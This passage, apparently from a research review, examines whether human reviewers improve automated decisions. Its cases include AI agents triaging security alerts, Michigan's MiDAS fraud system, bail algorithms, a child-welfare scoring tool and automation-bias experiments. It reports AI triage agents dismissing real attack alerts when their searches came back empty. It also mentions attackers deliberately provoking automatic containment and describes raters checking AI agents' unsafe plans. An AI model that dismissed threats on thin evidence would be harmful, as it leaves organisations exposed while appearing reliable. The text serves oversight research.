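This is good evidence that analysts can have useful information the software lacks. The evidence that they corrected many outright errors is weaker. They closed seven of the tickets the assistant had labeled malicious as benign, but the researchers considered only one of those labels a clear mistake. The other six tickets could reasonably have been judged malicious or benign.

The published counts also imply that the analysts accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. Either the assistant missed no attacks or the analysts failed to catch any that it missed, and nobody checked which. According to the researchers, the analysts couldn't judge the assistant's accuracy independently because they had read its reasoning.

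The analysts used the assistant more when its work was easier to check. At first it paraphrased other systems' findings, and they used it on about 1% of the centre's tickets. Then the researchers made it attach screenshots of the original pages. Use reached 48% in the final four weeks, although it also rose after other changes to the tool. The three most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, but that estimate relies on their memory of how long tickets took without the assistant.

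#### Faster work in live operations

Microsoft has also studied Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security and IT staff. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared organisations that adopted it with others that hadn't. There was no significant difference in the first two months, but in the third, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group, a barely significant result. The study measured speed, so this result could reflect less careful investigation.

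In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), administrators with Copilot were 34.5% more accurate and took 29.8% less time on tasks such as working out why someone couldn't sign in. But the trial compared people with and without Copilot, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that people improved on Copilot's answers.

None of these studies compares reviewed with unreviewed verdicts on the same intrusion alerts. Microsoft's phishing data allow that comparison for emails, but emails differ from intrusion alerts in ways that could favour either human review or full automation. An email is largely self-contained, whereas an intrusion alert may make sense only to someone who knows the network.

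### Agents that dismiss alerts without review

Some researchers have scored AI agents on intrusion alerts without involving people. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network. Attacks had caused 225 of the alerts. Each agent could search the network's logs before dismissing or escalating an alert.

The best of the five systems missed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The best system raised almost no false alarms, so it was right on about 93% of all alerts even though it dismissed 91 that came from real attacks. An analyst who reviewed only the alerts it escalated would have found none of those 91. To find them, the analyst would have had to reopen about 1,100 dismissed alerts, of which roughly one in 12 came from an attack.

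The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But a search may return nothing simply because the agent searched for the wrong address or the wrong hour. A human reviewer could catch this error by checking what the agent searched for, without repeating the whole investigation.

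Two of the designs had the AI check its own decision, and both made the results worse. One corrected 16 errors but made 79 correct decisions wrong, while the other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent in which one AI proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The third AI corrected 31 proposed verdicts without making any correct ones wrong, and the full system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. Software may therefore provide some of the benefits that people expect from human review, if the reviewing software works separately from the software it checks.

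The improved agent also leaves fewer missed attacks for a human reviewer to find. Suppose analysts reviewed every dismissed alert and rejected 54% of the wrong dismissals and 14% of the correct ones, as they did in the phishing trial. With the best of the five common designs, they would recover about 49 attack alerts and add about 140 false alarms, or three for each attack alert recovered. With the improved agent, they would recover about four attack alerts and add about the same number of false alarms, or nearly 40 for each one recovered.

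The test has serious limits. The researchers designed the improved agent after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on new ones. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from harmless ones in hindsight. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Models newer than GPT-4.1 might also miss fewer attacks.

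Performance also depends heavily on the information the software has. *CT0* (2026) ranked 1.59 million alerts using little more than the name of the detection rule and rough counts. With capacity to review a quarter of the alert groups, analysts following this ranking would have seen only 6% of the groups linked to attacks, far fewer than with random selection. Ranking groups by their number of alerts would have raised that to 42%. A prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) got every alert right, but it was tested on only six invented alerts.

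Companies that sell such agents advertise large gains in speed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. That conclusion is reasonable given tests like these, but it doesn't establish that adding a reviewer improves the decisions.

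### Reports of software flaws

Security teams also use AI to search code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. A reported vulnerability is often easier to verify than an alert, because a developer can run the supposed attack and see whether it works. But, as with documents that software leaves out, developers who check only the reports won't find the flaws the AI missed.

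False reports can take up much of analysts' time. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI-generated text and only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four people examined each report, often for half an hour or more. If three people spent half an hour each, the project would have used 30 hours of work for every real vulnerability. That total includes time spent on false reports written by people, and later AI models may produce better reports.

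When AI comments on code before a person reviews it, the comments can also steer that person's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Rosalia Tufano and colleagues tested this with 29 experts. The experts considered most of the AI's comments valid, but concentrated on the code it had mentioned. They found more minor problems than people who reviewed without AI, but did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. The results suggest that a reviewer who starts from the AI's comments may overlook the same flaws as the AI. They don't show what a person adds to an AI review, because the experiment compared aided with unaided reviewers.

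### When review delays the response

In security, a correct decision can come too late. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated this trade-off between accuracy and speed on 73 attack cases. Under one policy, a simulated analyst reviewed every alert. Under the other, software immediately isolated a device or account when an AI model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts the model judged benign, and left the rest to the analyst.

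Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, while the automatic policy contained 17 in a median of 8.9 minutes. The automatic policy contained fewer largely because the model closed alerts that the simulated analyst would have acted on, though real analysts might miss more than the simulated one. The automatic policy reduced the analyst's work from 76 reviews a day to six. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. Raising the confidence threshold to 95% reduced the total to 14 a day and the actions against harmless activity to 1.3.

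Whether to act before review depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *d* the delay that review causes, *h* the harm an attack does per minute and *w* the cost of acting wrongly. If the reviewer would always decide correctly, acting at once is better when

*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

In the simulation, 14 of every 16 automatic actions were justified, so *p* is 0.875. Suppose that review takes 20 minutes and that an employee loses an hour of work when a laptop is wrongly isolated. Acting without review is then better if each minute of a real attack does more harm than about 26 seconds of lost work. If the action deletes files that would take 200 hours to restore, the threshold rises to almost an hour and a half of lost work. If nobody can restore the files, there may be no rate of harm that justifies deleting them without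 review.

A team can also let the software isolate the laptop and have an analyst review the decision afterwards. This is still full automation, but the analyst can reconnect the laptop if the software was wrong. Reviewing later limits the disruption from a false alarm without giving the attacker an extra 20 minutes. If the software deletes files instead, the analyst can't undo the mistake.

Even reversible actions can do lasting harm at the wrong moment. In the simulation, one wrongful action isolated an engineer who was working on an incident. Attackers might also provoke such actions deliberately. Marcio Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026) examines how they could manipulate automatic containment to disrupt a company's operations, and recommends limiting what the containment system can do.

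Analysts can always reopen a dismissed alert, but they are less likely to learn that a dismissal was wrong than that a laptop was isolated by mistake. An employee whose laptop has been wrongly isolated will soon call the help desk, while an intruder whose alert has been dismissed has every reason to stay quiet.

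## Courts and agencies with and without human review

Wrong decisions can go unnoticed even when the people affected have strong reason to complain. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find benefit fraud and impose penalties. Gilman (2026) reports in the law review article *Code and Consequences* that most of the accused didn't learn of the finding until the appeal deadline had passed. The agency later re-examined tens of thousands of these cases. The software had decided some alone and staff had helped decide others, so the results seem to offer a direct comparison of full automation with human review.

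### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS followed fixed rules. A federal appeals court's 2023 opinion, published by FindLaw, describes "logic trees" that led to a finding of fraud if a person failed to return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. According to Gilman, MiDAS posted the questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Because it searched six years of records, many of the people it flagged had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency could then demand up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

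*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the final results of the agency's review. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

The 93% error rate given in many accounts, including Gilman's, comes from the first part of the review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim counts for the cases with staff involvement. If the final totals include all the early cases, the agency must have reversed a smaller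 share of the cases it reviewed later.

| Who made the finding | Reversed in the interim count | Reversed in the final count | Implied rate for the later cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 20,965 of 22,427 (93%) | 85% of 40,195 | about 74% |
| Computer, with staff involvement | 6,872 of 14,454 (47.5%) | 44% of 22,589 | about 38% |

The agency may have started with its weakest cases. It may also have changed how it sorted them, because in May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, over 5,000 more than in August. The final figures are better because they cover every unappealed penalty in the period.

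#### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of review

The 41-point gap between the two groups could have arisen even if the investigators corrected nothing, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. If they mostly handled cases in which the person had replied, the computer-only group would contain most of the people who never saw the questionnaire, and more of its findings would be wrong. The agency's descriptions of the investigators' work are also vague. In January 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) mentioned "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant". By May, the agency was describing it as "some level of staff involvement".

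The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out everyone investigators had cleared, and a catch rate can't be calculated. Suppose 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were wrong, as in the computer-only group. To reduce that share to 44%, investigators would have had to clear 73 of the 85 innocent people and none of the 15 guilty ones, a catch rate of 86%. If instead only 44% of the cases they received were wrong and they cleared nobody, the catch rate would be zero. A rate near 86% seems unlikely, since Gilman reports that the agency laid off nearly its entire fraud investigation unit when it introduced MiDAS.

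#### How staff shared the machine's error

According to the agency, 72% of the 6,872 early reversals in cases with staff involvement, or about 4,950, were of fraud findings that had depended on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, someone might earn $1,000 a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Their average is $385 a week, so they appear to have hidden wages in the eight weeks when they truthfully reported none.

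An investigator who opened that file would have seen the same quarterly total and report of no earnings, and rechecking the arithmetic would have confirmed the accusation. Only a weekly breakdown from the employer could have shown the mistake, and the agency says employers were often reluctant to provide one. Averaging was also the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so staff who followed the rules would have made the same error without a computer.

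Other errors should have been easier for staff to catch. In 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the person and learned something new. In another 5%, it found that it hadn't overpaid the person, which rules out fraud. Excluding the wage cases, the agency reversed about one in five findings. Its announcements don't include the same breakdown for computer-only cases, so we can't tell whether staff did better than the computer on the errors they could see.

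In these figures, a "wrong" fraud finding may still have involved an overpayment. In August 2017 the agency said that in most reversals the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. It described the cases involving quarterly wages as "other cases", which is hard to reconcile with the 72% it had reported in May. A human reviewer could have asked about intent, but MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of it.

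Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, made a similar mistake in a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which spread people's annual income evenly across two-week periods. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that Centrelink sent tens of thousands of letters telling people to prove that they hadn't claimed too much. More than 20% of recipients got the letter in error or owed much less than it stated. This figure can't be compared directly with the Michigan figures, because it concerns letters asking for proof and they concern final findings of fraud. It also doesn't show what human review would have achieved. Staff who received only the averaged income would have had as little chance of finding the error as Michigan's investigators had.

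### A scoring fault at a child-welfare hotline

People did better when they could see facts the software had got wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. It showed a single risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

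A fault in the tool's database queries returned some of its input data as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake.

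They responded more strongly when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest these were good choices, since the county went on to provide services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

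If the recalculated scores are the reference standard, workers overruled 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones. The second figure would be a very high false-override rate in document review. But closing a high-risk case wasn't necessarily an error, because the score measured only risk, and workers also had to consider the new allegation, any recent investigation and the county's limited capacity.

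The main objection to De-Arteaga and colleagues' study is that it judges workers' decisions against the tool's own corrected scores. Workers could look at the records behind a score, so they would tend to agree with the corrected score even if it predicted harm to children poorly. The results of the investigations partly answer this objection, but nobody knows what investigations would have found in the cases that workers closed. Some records had also changed since the call, for example because staff had identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. An investigation could therefore have altered the "correct" score used to judge the decision to investigate. The researchers think such changes had less effect than the tool's fault.

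The study is good evidence that people can limit the damage from a broken tool, but it doesn't show that they would improve on a working one, because the county never made decisions from the score alone. The share of investigated cases that led to services rose from 18% to 21% after the tool was introduced, but that compares workers without the tool to workers with it.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

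Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how bail software would have performed alone and found that most judges made its results worse. They studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the software adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record and recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges can overrule it for any reason. In 37,855 cases, they rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

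The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. A judge can reduce misconduct by detaining more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 83% with the lowest risk scores had been released.

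Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this using the court's shift system, which matched judges and defendants more or less by chance. For each judge, they plotted the defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate, then extended the trend to the point where everyone is released. They repeated this for defendants below a series of risk-score cut-offs to estimate how the software would perform at each release rate.

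On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the software's decisions alone would have. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software, 10% did better, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

#### How much depends on the detained

The weakest point is the estimate for detained defendants. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9%, but the extended trend implies that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of the detained would have missed court or been rearrested. That would mean judges detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released.

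That is possible, but small changes in the trend make a large difference. Extending the trend another way puts the misconduct rate for the whole group at 13.5%, which implies a rate of only about 2% among detained defendants, and that is hard to believe. If the researchers had assumed nothing about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the software could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

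The central finding is more robust than that range suggests. In another test, the researchers extended each trend only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the software. The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and arrests for violent crimes, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more of one kind of misconduct by defendants to reduce another.

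Money bail also complicates the comparison. The study counts defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained, so some of the apparent differences between judges and the software depended on whether a defendant could raise the money. Judges had to guess this because the report they received gave no information about defendants' finances.

### What helpful reviewers knew

The judges who beat the software overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and they treated the facts it used, such as previous arrests, in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues therefore looked at private information, meaning anything a judge knew that the software didn't use. They built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the software's inputs alone. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct by defendants than the decisions the model predicted for them, which suggests that their private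 information helped. The other judges' decisions led to more misconduct than the model's predictions for them.

Much of this extra information was in the pretrial report. The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They gave too little weight to warnings that did predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might harm someone. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

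Reviewers need more than access to private information to correct errors. The hotline workers had information directly relevant to the error, because they could open records containing the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

Skill at using private information seems to persist. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges predicted from the first half to do one point worse than the software did about 0.7 points worse in the second. An organisation could in principle measure its reviewers and give more discretion to those whose overrides help, but it would need a lot of data. The bail study averaged about 600 cases per judge, and its estimates were still too imprecise to classify individual judges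 reliably.

#### Time and authority

The hotline workers had heard the call and had time to consult the records. Bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. In Michigan, the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered, according to Gilman, so people who could have explained a discrepancy often couldn't reach anyone. Lack of time may explain part of the difference in results. It may also explain part of the results in the court whose default judgments Worledge and colleagues audited, but none of these studies varied the time available.

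Reviewers' authority has a less obvious effect. Hotline workers needed approval to close cases labeled mandatory, yet they closed about a third of them. Bail judges needed no approval, and most used their discretion badly. In Michigan, an investigator could perhaps have dropped a single accusation, but probably couldn't have stopped the agency from averaging wages.

A recommendation can also change the consequences of disagreeing with it. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may get more of the blame if that person commits a crime. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, and Albright thinks the changed consequences may be the reason. Elections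 seem to add to the pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct.

Override counts don't show whether reviewers have enough authority or use it well. Charette describes an automated system for rating US veterans' disabilities that awarded considerably more than human raters would have approved. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. The excess awards suggest that many errors went uncorrected, though the same override rate would be good if only 2% of the ratings were wrong and staff had found them all. The stronger and weaker bail judges also had similar override rates but very different results.

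### What carries over to language models

All these systems predate current language models. MiDAS applied fixed rules, the bail software used a points table and the hotline tool was a statistical model that turned records into a score. None of them could interpret what a caller said or read a pretrial officer's notes. A current language model could do both, so it would have some of the information that only people could use when they improved on the older tools. People would keep an advantage where they could get new evidence, for example by telephoning an employer.

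A language model can also explain its verdict, whereas the hotline tool gave only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing workers the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. A language model's errors may be more scattered than those of Michigan's wage rule, which made the same mistake in thousands of cases and which the agency could fix with a single change. If so, reviewers would have less of a pattern to learn.

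The bail results are a poor guide to tasks where the answer already exists. A judge setting bail has to predict whether a defendant will return to court, but a lawyer can check a citation by reading the case. Someone who predicts behaviour less accurately than software may still be very good at finding a false quotation. Alert triage and fraud detection fall in between, because the facts exist but the reviewer may not be able to get them.

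If a law firm gives a language model and its human reviewers the same protocol, and that protocol defines relevance too narrowly, both will tend to reject the same relevant documents, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Giving the reviewers more time wouldn't help much unless someone also questioned the protocol.

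## Automation bias and reviewers' deference to the machine

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output may have made the same mistake independently, as Michigan's investigators probably did when they followed the agency's rule on averaging wages. In automation bias, seeing the machine's output causes the mistake. Measuring this bias requires comparing people who saw a wrong output with people who judged the same item without it. In Microsoft's phishing trial, this comparison showed that false "not malicious" verdicts raised the share of malicious emails that analysts missed from 17% to 46%.

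Reviewers can't make results less accurate than the machine's just by deferring to it. If review makes the results worse, reviewers must have made the opposite mistake and overruled correct outputs.

### Trust, inattention and anchoring

Accepting most outputs can be sensible. If software is right 95% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who can't tell which outputs are wrong does best by accepting them all. Trust becomes a bias when the reviewer fails to weigh contrary evidence that they have or could easily get.

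Simple deference may even explain some successes that look like careful questioning. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and took the model's word on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

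Inattention is hard to distinguish from deference, because a lawyer who approves a draft unread leaves the same record as one who reads it and trusts it too much. Logs of what the reviewer opened can help. A lawyer who never opened the cited case didn't check it, while one who read the case and still accepted a wrong summary may have deferred to the software. More review time might help the first lawyer but not necessarily the second.

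People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency called anchoring. A colleague's label could cause this as easily as a machine's. An experimenter could test for it by telling some reviewers that a wrong label came from software and others that it came from a colleague. If both groups made the same mistakes, trust in machines would not be the cause.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

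Researchers call it an error of commission when a person follows a machine's wrong advice, such as when a lawyer deletes a valid clause because software marked it as unenforceable. They call it an error of omission when a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, such as when a lawyer reads only the highlighted clauses of a contract and overlooks an unlimited liability in another clause.

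A missed problem is evidence of automation bias only if the reviewer could have seen it, so attacks that raised no alert do not count. The code reviewers who concentrated on the lines an AI had commented on are a better example, because they could see all the code.

Most experiments show participants a machine answer for every item, so they measure errors of commission. To measure omissions, a researcher could plant an error in a passage that the software left unmarked, then show the same passage to other reviewers in a copy of the document with no markings.

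### The pooled experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

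Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

The average hides the opposite results mentioned earlier, a loss where the AI was better than the person (*g* = −0.54) and a gain where the person was better (*g* = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Where the AI was better, those people must have overruled it too often or on the wrong items.

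One of the pooled studies shows the contrast using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The participants judging hotel reviews were only slightly more accurate than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

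The results differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. An estimated 97.7% of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than sampling error (a statistic called *I*²). The comparison is also slightly biased against human-machine combinations, because it sets them against the better of two measured scores, which chance tends to inflate, especially in small experiments.

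Few of these experiments resemble legal or security review. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of answers, a format similar to checking a verdict, but the participants were often online workers or students judging unfamiliar material. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the experiments predate frontier language models and many used simple classifiers.

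#### The 2026 update

The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues partly answers that objection, because it covers only generative AI and finds the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 54 experiments. Leaving out eight with unusual results reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

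In some respects, the update measures something even less like review. It combines measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality, so writing an essay faster with a chatbot can count as a gain even though nobody has checked a finished output. It also excludes preprints. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results were less likely to reach a journal.

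AI agents carried out every stage of the update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. An AI model from another company then checked 30 more at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even with no such errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all the papers could contain them, and two AI models may overlook the same mistakes.

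### Raters who saw a model's suggestions

The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues comes closer to testing deference, because it separates the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The researchers recruited 416 raters online. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, and raters could edit them.

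Where Sonnet was wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with its suggestions. Where Gemini was wrong, accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% unaided to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. With Sonnet's suggestions, raters gave about 220 fewer correct answers where Sonnet was wrong and about 190 more where it was right.

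Treating the raters' answers as final gives the following approximate rates, with the break-even error rate calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison | Raters right where model was wrong | Raters wrong where model was right | Break-even error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet, raters unaided | 37% | 24% | 39% | 35% |
| Sonnet, raters saw candidates | 21% | 16% | 44% | 35% |
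| Gemini, raters unaided | 36% | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| Gemini, raters saw subtasks | 22% | 11% | 33% | 37% |

Sonnet's suggestions moved the raters further from being useful reviewers, because the catch rate fell proportionally more than the false-override rate. With Gemini's subtasks, the false-override rate fell more, and the raters were about one point more accurate than Gemini alone. A lower catch rate therefore doesn't prove that assistance made review worse, but it can still be dangerous where missed errors do the most harm. On detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, while they became better at recognising safe plans.

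The comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of crowd raters may explain part of the change. Sonnet and Gemini also answered some of the factual questions with web search when working alone but without it when helping raters, so Sonnet did not always mislead raters on the questions it got wrong alone. By contrast, in a small test by Xu and colleagues, people shown a model's top two answers were 17.4 points more accurate where the model was right and no less accurate where it was wrong.

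### Ranked fingerprints and scored faces

Fingerprint examiners have worked with machine suggestions for decades. Software searches a database for prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene and gives the examiner a ranked list of candidates. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes an experiment, published in a journal in 2012, in which researchers changed these lists without the examiners' knowledge.

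The researchers slipped 160 marks, each with a list of candidate prints, into the normal casework of each of 23 qualified examiners. Some lists had no matching print. In the others, the match was first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Examiners had to compare each mark with every candidate on its list, making 55,200 comparisons in all.

Examiners failed to identify about 26% of the matches at the top of the list, 31% of those near the bottom and 26% of those in last place, differences that could be due to chance. But they spent longest on the first candidate, and when they worked quickly they were more likely to miss a match further down. Haste and trust in the ranking may have combined to cause these misses. The experiment can't show that haste was a cause, since examiners chose how long to spend.

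Examiners rarely made false identifications, but most of those they made were of the first two candidates on a list. They made 49, or 12 after the researchers excluded lists on which an examiner had reported two or more matches, probably by clicking twice. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made four, each of a print placed above the true match.

Dror and Wertheim consider these four errors evidence of bias from the ranking. The prints' similarity may also explain the errors, because the non-matching prints apparently stayed in the software's order, with the closest lookalikes first. People also tend to favour the first of several options even when the order is random. In separate tests, changing the software's similarity scores had no detectable effect on the examiners.

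In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a robbery suspect and three candidate faces, and randomly gave the faces scores of 98, 90 and 84. The scores influenced how similar the faces looked to the suspect, but not which face people chose. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face scored 98 as more similar to the suspect (4.2) than the face scored 84 (3.2). Among the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the face with the highest score and 33.6% chose the face with the lowest.

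None of the candidates was the suspect, so all 110 made a false identification, and the scores didn't determine which candidate they chose. A randomly assigned note about a person's past had more effect, which is contextual bias rather than automation bias. In a second task, 51% of those who picked someone chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, a description assigned at random to one of three men. Most participants failed the attention check, which may have weakened any effect of the scores.

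Stewart and Kukucka write that examiners in the fingerprint experiment more often declared a match for whichever print came first, whether or not it was a true match. The original results are weaker than their summary, because a print's position had no overall effect on how often examiners recognised true matches.

### What reduces deference

#### Explanations and opposing arguments

An explanation could help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong answer, but it could also make that answer more convincing. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested both possibilities at Google DeepMind. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

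When raters saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71% for unaided raters. On the sentences it had got wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The pooled evidence on explanations is inconsistent. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 update associates them with larger gains over people alone, but describes that analysis as exploratory. Experiments that included an explanation may also have differed in other ways.

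Reviewers could instead see arguments for both answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and told them that the model they could consult was right most of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for each answer. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but not overall. A team that worries more about accepting the model's errors than about overriding it needlessly might still try this. When Jain and colleagues showed raters opposing arguments, the raters did no better or worse than unaided raters, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments.

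#### Evidence without a verdict

Raters did best when Jain and colleagues showed them only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, so the evidence did not make them less accurate. Search results without selected quotations made no difference.

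A reviewer who sees the evidence the machine gathered but not its answer has to make a new decision, which may take longer than checking the machine's. The assistant in the default-judgment experiment showed quotations and a recommendation together, so we can't tell from that experiment whether students would have caught more errors with the quotations alone.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing raters the verdict, reasoning and confidence score now reduced their accuracy. A tool that helps new contract lawyers might therefore do nothing for experienced ones, or mislead them.

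Gathering evidence also doesn't guarantee that people will weigh it fairly. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

#### Answering first

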